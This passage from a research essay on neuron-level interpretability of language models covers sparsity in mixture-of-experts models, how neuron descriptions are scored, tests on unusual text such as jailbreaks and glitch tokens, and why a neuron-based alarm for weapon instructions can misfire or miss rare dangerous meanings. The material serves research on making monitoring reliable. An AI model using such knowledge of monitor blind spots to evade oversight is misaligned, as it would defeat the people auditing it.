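The study's title, *LLMs are not already clean*, goes further than these numbers do, because how often a neuron is active doesn't determine how many roles it has. The numbers do affect how much work is left for an observer. If Cammarata's figure of 2–4% for poles that nobody yet understands applied to the active neurons of the largest Gemma 3 model, about 6,000 to 11,000 neurons that are not yet understood would be needed on every token.

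The study also found that the 7.8% figure from Tigges and colleagues omits some of the neurons they kept. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert, a block of neurons that runs on every token, which they left intact. When inneratom-ai counted its neurons as kept, the share rose to about 18%. When inneratom-ai instead ranked all the neurons together, including those in the shared expert, keeping 12% gave the same rise in loss. That is still sparse, and lower than in the largest Gemma 3 model, but about 1.5 times the original figure.

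Another objection is that expert neurons may look specific because they receive only the tokens sent by a router, which chooses the experts for each token. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that the neurons' strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens only when measured on the tokens the router had selected. Grouping the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens beforehand.

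In those models, knowing which expert ran helps identify what caused an activation, much as knowing another neuron's activation does. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The result may not hold there, because the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

It takes many neurons to keep the whole model's predictions nearly intact, but a particular prediction can depend on very few. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looks for "communities", groups of neurons that recur across texts, without specifying their functions in advance. A community is necessary if ablating it substantially changes the next-token probabilities. It is sufficient if ablating the other MLP neurons in the same layers leaves those probabilities largely the same.

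In one case, six neurons and four "always on" ones largely preserved the prediction without the rest of the MLP computation in six layers. The median KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, was 0.053. The always-on neurons show that a neuron can be needed for a prediction without identifying what the prediction is about. Many prompts remained unexplained, either because their computations need many neurons or because the search missed the right ones. This result and Arora and colleagues' verb circuits support reading small groups of neurons together, but they do not show that such groups exist for every behaviour.

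### Accuracy against random text

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and describe each neuron. A judge model then used each description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. Its predictions were correct 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

Random passages are usually easy to tell apart from passages that make a neuron fire, even when the neuron's description is too broad. Suppose a neuron fires only on Colorado but its description says "US states", and 2% of random passages mention a state. If half of the test passages make the neuron fire and the other half are random, a judge who follows the description will be right 99% of the time. If the other half were about Utah and Texas instead, the same judge would be right only 50% of the time. Testing against near misses like these would therefore be a much better way to check whether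 a description is specific enough.

A description can also score highly while omitting one of a neuron's meanings. With the same balance of passages, a description that omits a meaning behind a tenth of the firings but makes no other errors would score 95%. If the omitted meaning were behind a hundredth of the firings, the score would be 99.5%.

*DUNE* (2026) splits neurons into subunits and shows three neurons that are hard to capture in one description, all from layer 16 of a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters. One responds to web styling and conversational prose, and its description scored 0.64. Another responds to chemical, biological and software-related passages, and its description scored 0.79. The third responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, yet its description scored 0.93.

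These are only three neurons from a very small model, so they don't show how common the problem is. *DUNE* divided each neuron into 19 to 24 subunits, but several subunits could belong to one meaning, so a neuron may have fewer roles than subunits. The third neuron shows that a high description score does not guarantee a single role.

The second test that Tigges and colleagues ran is harder. A model used the description to simulate the neuron's activation on each token in its high-activation range, and the researchers measured how much of the damage from ablating the neuron the simulated values repaired:

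recovered share = damage repaired by the simulation / most damage that could be repaired

The result was 73% of the repairable damage, which can be less than the total damage. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that were repairable, a recovery of 73% would repair about 0.0058, or 58% of the total.

This is strong evidence that the descriptions capture much of what the model uses, since it depends on the size of each activation and its effect. It also shows what matters for the output better than a correlation does. But it gives little weight to rare meanings, for the same reason that the ranking of modes does. If the tornado mode caused 3% of the repairable damage, a description that ignored it would lose at most three points.

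The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. They would be unlikely to manage this with a description that only happened to fit the observed examples. The test confirms that the described cause drives the neuron, but not that it is the only cause. An agent that knew only that a neuron responds to Colorado could write a passage about Colorado that activates it very strongly, and never discover that it also responds to tornadoes.

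Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron seldom adds two unrelated concepts at once. This evidence about neurons' outputs supports the general case that many neurons have one main role. The work comes from Anthropic's fellowship programme and includes Llama, so it gives some independent support for studying neurons. But it does not replicate the 90% estimate or the modes, because a neuron can make the same contribution in response to two unrelated causes.

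### Text outside the corpus

All of these results depend on the text the researchers used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what the prompts and documents behind Tigges and colleagues' results contained. This matters because the research was originally meant, in part, to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, and explaining what a neuron does in familiar text may be of limited help with that.

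The post proposes several kinds of text for further tests:

- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, such as observations from a randomly generated system with partly hidden states;
- random words and phrases strung together;
- "glitch" tokens, which are strings that make a model behave strangely;
- system prompts and other documents that training has given special weight;
- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts.

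A neuron might keep its usual role in all of these. But in random phrases, the usual relation between a neuron and its neighbours may not hold, and a malicious prompt could be designed to exploit an unusual cause of activation. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already found, in BERT's sentence vectors, that a component's apparent meaning could change from one ordinary collection of text to another. The agents in Tigges and colleagues' study wrote texts that go beyond the corpus, but mainly in the direction that each description suggests.

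Even in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, a cause that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear about ten times. If its activations were weaker than those of the main subject, it might never reach a list of top examples. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, which makes the pattern less likely to be peculiar to one model or model size. As testingthewaters points out, models with non-public architectures remain untested.

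The post also suggests judging an explanation by whether it reveals more about the model's behaviour than reading the prompt does. A Colorado neuron adds little when the prompt mentions Colorado. The Texas neurons in the question about Dallas are more informative, because the question doesn't contain the word "Texas" and their activity shows an intermediate step. But when a neuron represents something the prompt doesn't mention, its meaning is harder to check against the text, so an undetected second meaning is more likely to mislead.

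### Monitoring a neuron with a rare second meaning

Suppose a company raises an alarm whenever a neuron for weapon-making instructions fires strongly. The neuron seems to have one role because, in the text used to audit it, 99% of strong firings are on such instructions and 1% are on something harmless. If the instructions are 1,000 times rarer in users' text than in the audit text, and the harmless cause is equally common in both, only about 9% of the alarms will be correct.

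Raising the threshold helps only if the harmless cause produces weaker activations than the instructions do. Otherwise the monitor needs other evidence, such as a neuron that responds to the harmless cause but not to the instructions, or a trained classifier like those Shone and Dunlap compared with neurons.

A neuron with a harmless main role might also fire on something dangerous, which is harder to notice than the reverse because a reviewer who trusts the neuron's description would dismiss the activation. An audit could be accurate about 99.9% of the neuron's strong firings and still miss the dangerous ones. If a meaning accounts for one strong firing in 1,000, an auditor has to examine about 3,000 strong firings, taken from the kind of text the monitor will read, to have a 95% chance of seeing that meaning even once.
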